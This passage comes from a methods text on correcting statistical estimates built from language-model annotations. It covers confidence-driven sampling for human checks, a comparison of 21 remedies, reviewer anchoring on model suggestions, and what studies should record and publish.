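For misinformation and toxicity, the correction improves greatly on the model's labels but much less on human labels alone. With the correction, 100 human labels were equivalent to about 135 human labels alone for misinformation and about 104 for toxicity. For emotion, the uncorrected labels gave the closest estimates, but their 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 67 percent of the time.

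### Checking the doubtful items more often

When texts are checked at random, most of the human effort goes to labels that are already right. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this with confidence-driven inference. The language model labels each text and gives a probability that its label is right. After people have labelled a first batch, a small statistical model is trained to predict the language model's errors from these probabilities. Texts with a higher predicted error get a higher chance of a human check, and the prediction improves as more human labels come in. The method divides each correction by the text's chance of selection, as Egami and colleagues do, and sets the weight $\lambda$ to minimize the estimate's error.

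Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 labels are doubtful and 40 percent of them are wrong, while only 2.5 percent of the other 8,000 are wrong. The best chance of checking a label is proportional to the square root of its group's error rate, so people should check doubtful labels at four times the rate of the others. With 400 checks, they would check 200 labels from each group. The standard error due to the model's mistakes would fall from about 1.6 points with random selection to 1.3, the same reduction as from 225 extra random checks.

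Gligorić and colleagues report that their method reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25 percent in studies of politeness, stance and media bias. In all three, the model's labels were more accurate when its stated confidence was higher. This is not true of every model and task, and an uninformative confidence score would remove the gain from using confidence to select items for human labeling. The confidence intervals would still be valid in large samples. In small samples, a wrong label given with high confidence can distort the estimate, because an item with a 1 percent chance of selection counts 100 times if it is selected.

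All three methods correct totals, averages or regression coefficients. They don't show which of the unchecked messages are wrong, so they can't correct a map or a patient's record. Camuffo and colleagues rule out model annotation for high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as hiring or diagnosis, partly because a person must be accountable for them. The methods also treat the human labels as correct. If the people who label the sample use a poor codebook, the correction will move the estimate towards their mistakes.

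For estimates, though, correction makes task design matter much less. A model may mark 15 percent of tweets as hate speech with one prompt and 50 percent with another, but after correction against the same kind of human labels, both prompts should give about the same estimate. A worse prompt mainly makes the confidence interval wider.

### A comparison of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies on the comparisons they had redone with machine labels. For each remedy, they chose items for human labelling at random, by low confidence, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone or combined them with model labels, either with or without a correction. Any model labels came from a random model, GPT-4o, or the model that did best on the checked items.

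With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10 percent of the comparisons without a real difference were found significant. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised this rate to 30 to 38 percent. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed real effects far more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any remedy that used a model.

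This is compatible with the results from the methods' developers because the studies measured different things. The developers looked at whether intervals contain the true value and how wide they are, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether a result was significant. A wide interval that includes both the true difference and zero counts as a success for containing the true value, but as a missed effect when the test is significance.

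Much of the problem comes from having few human labels. Suppose 10,000 texts fall into two equal groups with true rates of 20 and 25 percent, and people label 50 texts from each group. Using only the human labels, the standard error of the difference is 8.3 points, and a test would detect the difference about 9 percent of the time. If the model disagrees with people on 10 percent of texts, a correction that uses both sets of labels reduces the standard error to about 6.4 points and raises the detection rate to 12 percent. Pooling the human and model labels without correction gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, and a test would nearly always find a difference of this size. But it would also find one if the difference came entirely from unequal labelling errors in the two groups, so it misses few real effects partly because it declares so many differences significant.

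Human labels alone probably did better than the corrections partly because the datasets were small. The corrections are most useful when unchecked items greatly outnumber checked ones, but Baumann and colleagues allowed the human sample to make up as much as 70 percent of a dataset. Several of their datasets have about 2,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels cover half of the data, and even perfect model labels could only double the information. Drawing the human sample from the same labels that define the right conclusion may also have favored human labels alone. Rare categories may have hurt the corrections too, since some tasks have nearly 50 categories and a sample of 100 may contain only one or two examples of each.

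A researcher with a million texts and 1,000 human labels is therefore likely to gain more from a correction than these averages suggest. For a few thousand texts, it may be simpler to have people label a large share of them and not use the model.

Baumann and colleagues suggest uncorrected mixtures when missing an effect is the worse mistake, as in a replication. That advice is hard to follow if about a third of comparisons with no real difference will look significant. Choosing the model that performs best on the checked items is easier to recommend, although it lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

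### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Reviewers work faster when they are shown the model's label and asked to correct it, but they may lean towards the answer they have seen, an effect called anchoring. If they accept a share $a$ of the model's wrong labels and the true error rate is $e$, the measured error rate is only $(1-a)e$.

Suppose that anchoring had led the people who checked the 400 customer messages to accept half of the model's errors. They would have marked 28 percent as complaints instead of 25, and the corrected estimate would be 27 percent instead of 24. The standard error would also appear to fall, from 1.6 to 1.2 points, because the model and the reviewers would seem to disagree less. The 95 percent interval would run from 24.7 to 29.3 percent and exclude 24 percent, the estimate from independent labels.

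Checks for invented values are just as vulnerable. If a sample contains three invented values and reviewers have a 70 percent chance of accepting each one, the sample will appear free of invented values about a third of the time. The 1 percent limit would then be unjustified. Reviewers probably accept invented values most often when the values look plausible and the source is long, because confirming that a fact is missing means reading the whole source.

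How often people accept wrong suggestions depends on the task and on how much time they have. HeiGIT studied this for machine-drawn roads in an experiment with student mappers in Ghana. A project can also measure it by hiding the model's label from a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many errors the two halves find.

Coders can still benefit from seeing the model's answers while they develop the codebook. Törnberg recommends asking the model to explain labels the coders disagree with, but warns coders not to be "overly swayed" by it. Labels from those discussions shouldn't go into the validation sample. Hiding the model's answers may not be enough to keep crowd workers' labels independent, because some workers use language models to do the work. A worker who pastes the text into a chatbot can bring the same errors into the human labels, especially if the chatbot runs on the model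 under test.

### What to record and publish

A reader can judge machine-made labels only if the study records how the researchers produced them. Törnberg recommends a prompt codebook, which combines the instructions for human coders with the exact prompt and settings for the model. The table lists what a study should record and why.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and dates of use | The provider may change or withdraw the model |
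| Full prompt, batch size and order of questions | Each can change the labels |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and other settings | Defaults differ between versions |
| Raw replies and the rules for unusable ones | An "unknown" may hide a failed reply |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Shows how much labels vary with nothing changed |
| Results under other reasonable prompts, designs and models | Repeated runs don't reveal this variation |
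| How the validation items were chosen, with selection probabilities | The correction methods need them |
| Who labelled them, how well they agreed, and whether they saw the model's answer | Shows how far to trust the human labels |

Camuffo and colleagues want researchers to report how many prompts and models they used, how many times they sampled each prompt, and how they combined the results. From a one-line statement such as "five prompts, three runs each, two models, majority label", readers can see what kinds of variation the study could have detected. Reiter and colleagues' results suggest that a limited budget is better spent on alternative designs than on many repeats of one design, at least for questions of judgement.

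Researchers should also report the setups they tried and rejected. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts, settings and hypotheses before the analysis, then reporting the results of every registered setup. This makes it harder to pick a prompt because it gives the desired answer. Registration can't rule out earlier private experiments, which cost very little with a language model.

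They also recommend publishing the human and model labels with the analysis code. With these and the selection probabilities, other researchers can recalculate the error rates and the corrected estimate even after the provider has shut the model down.
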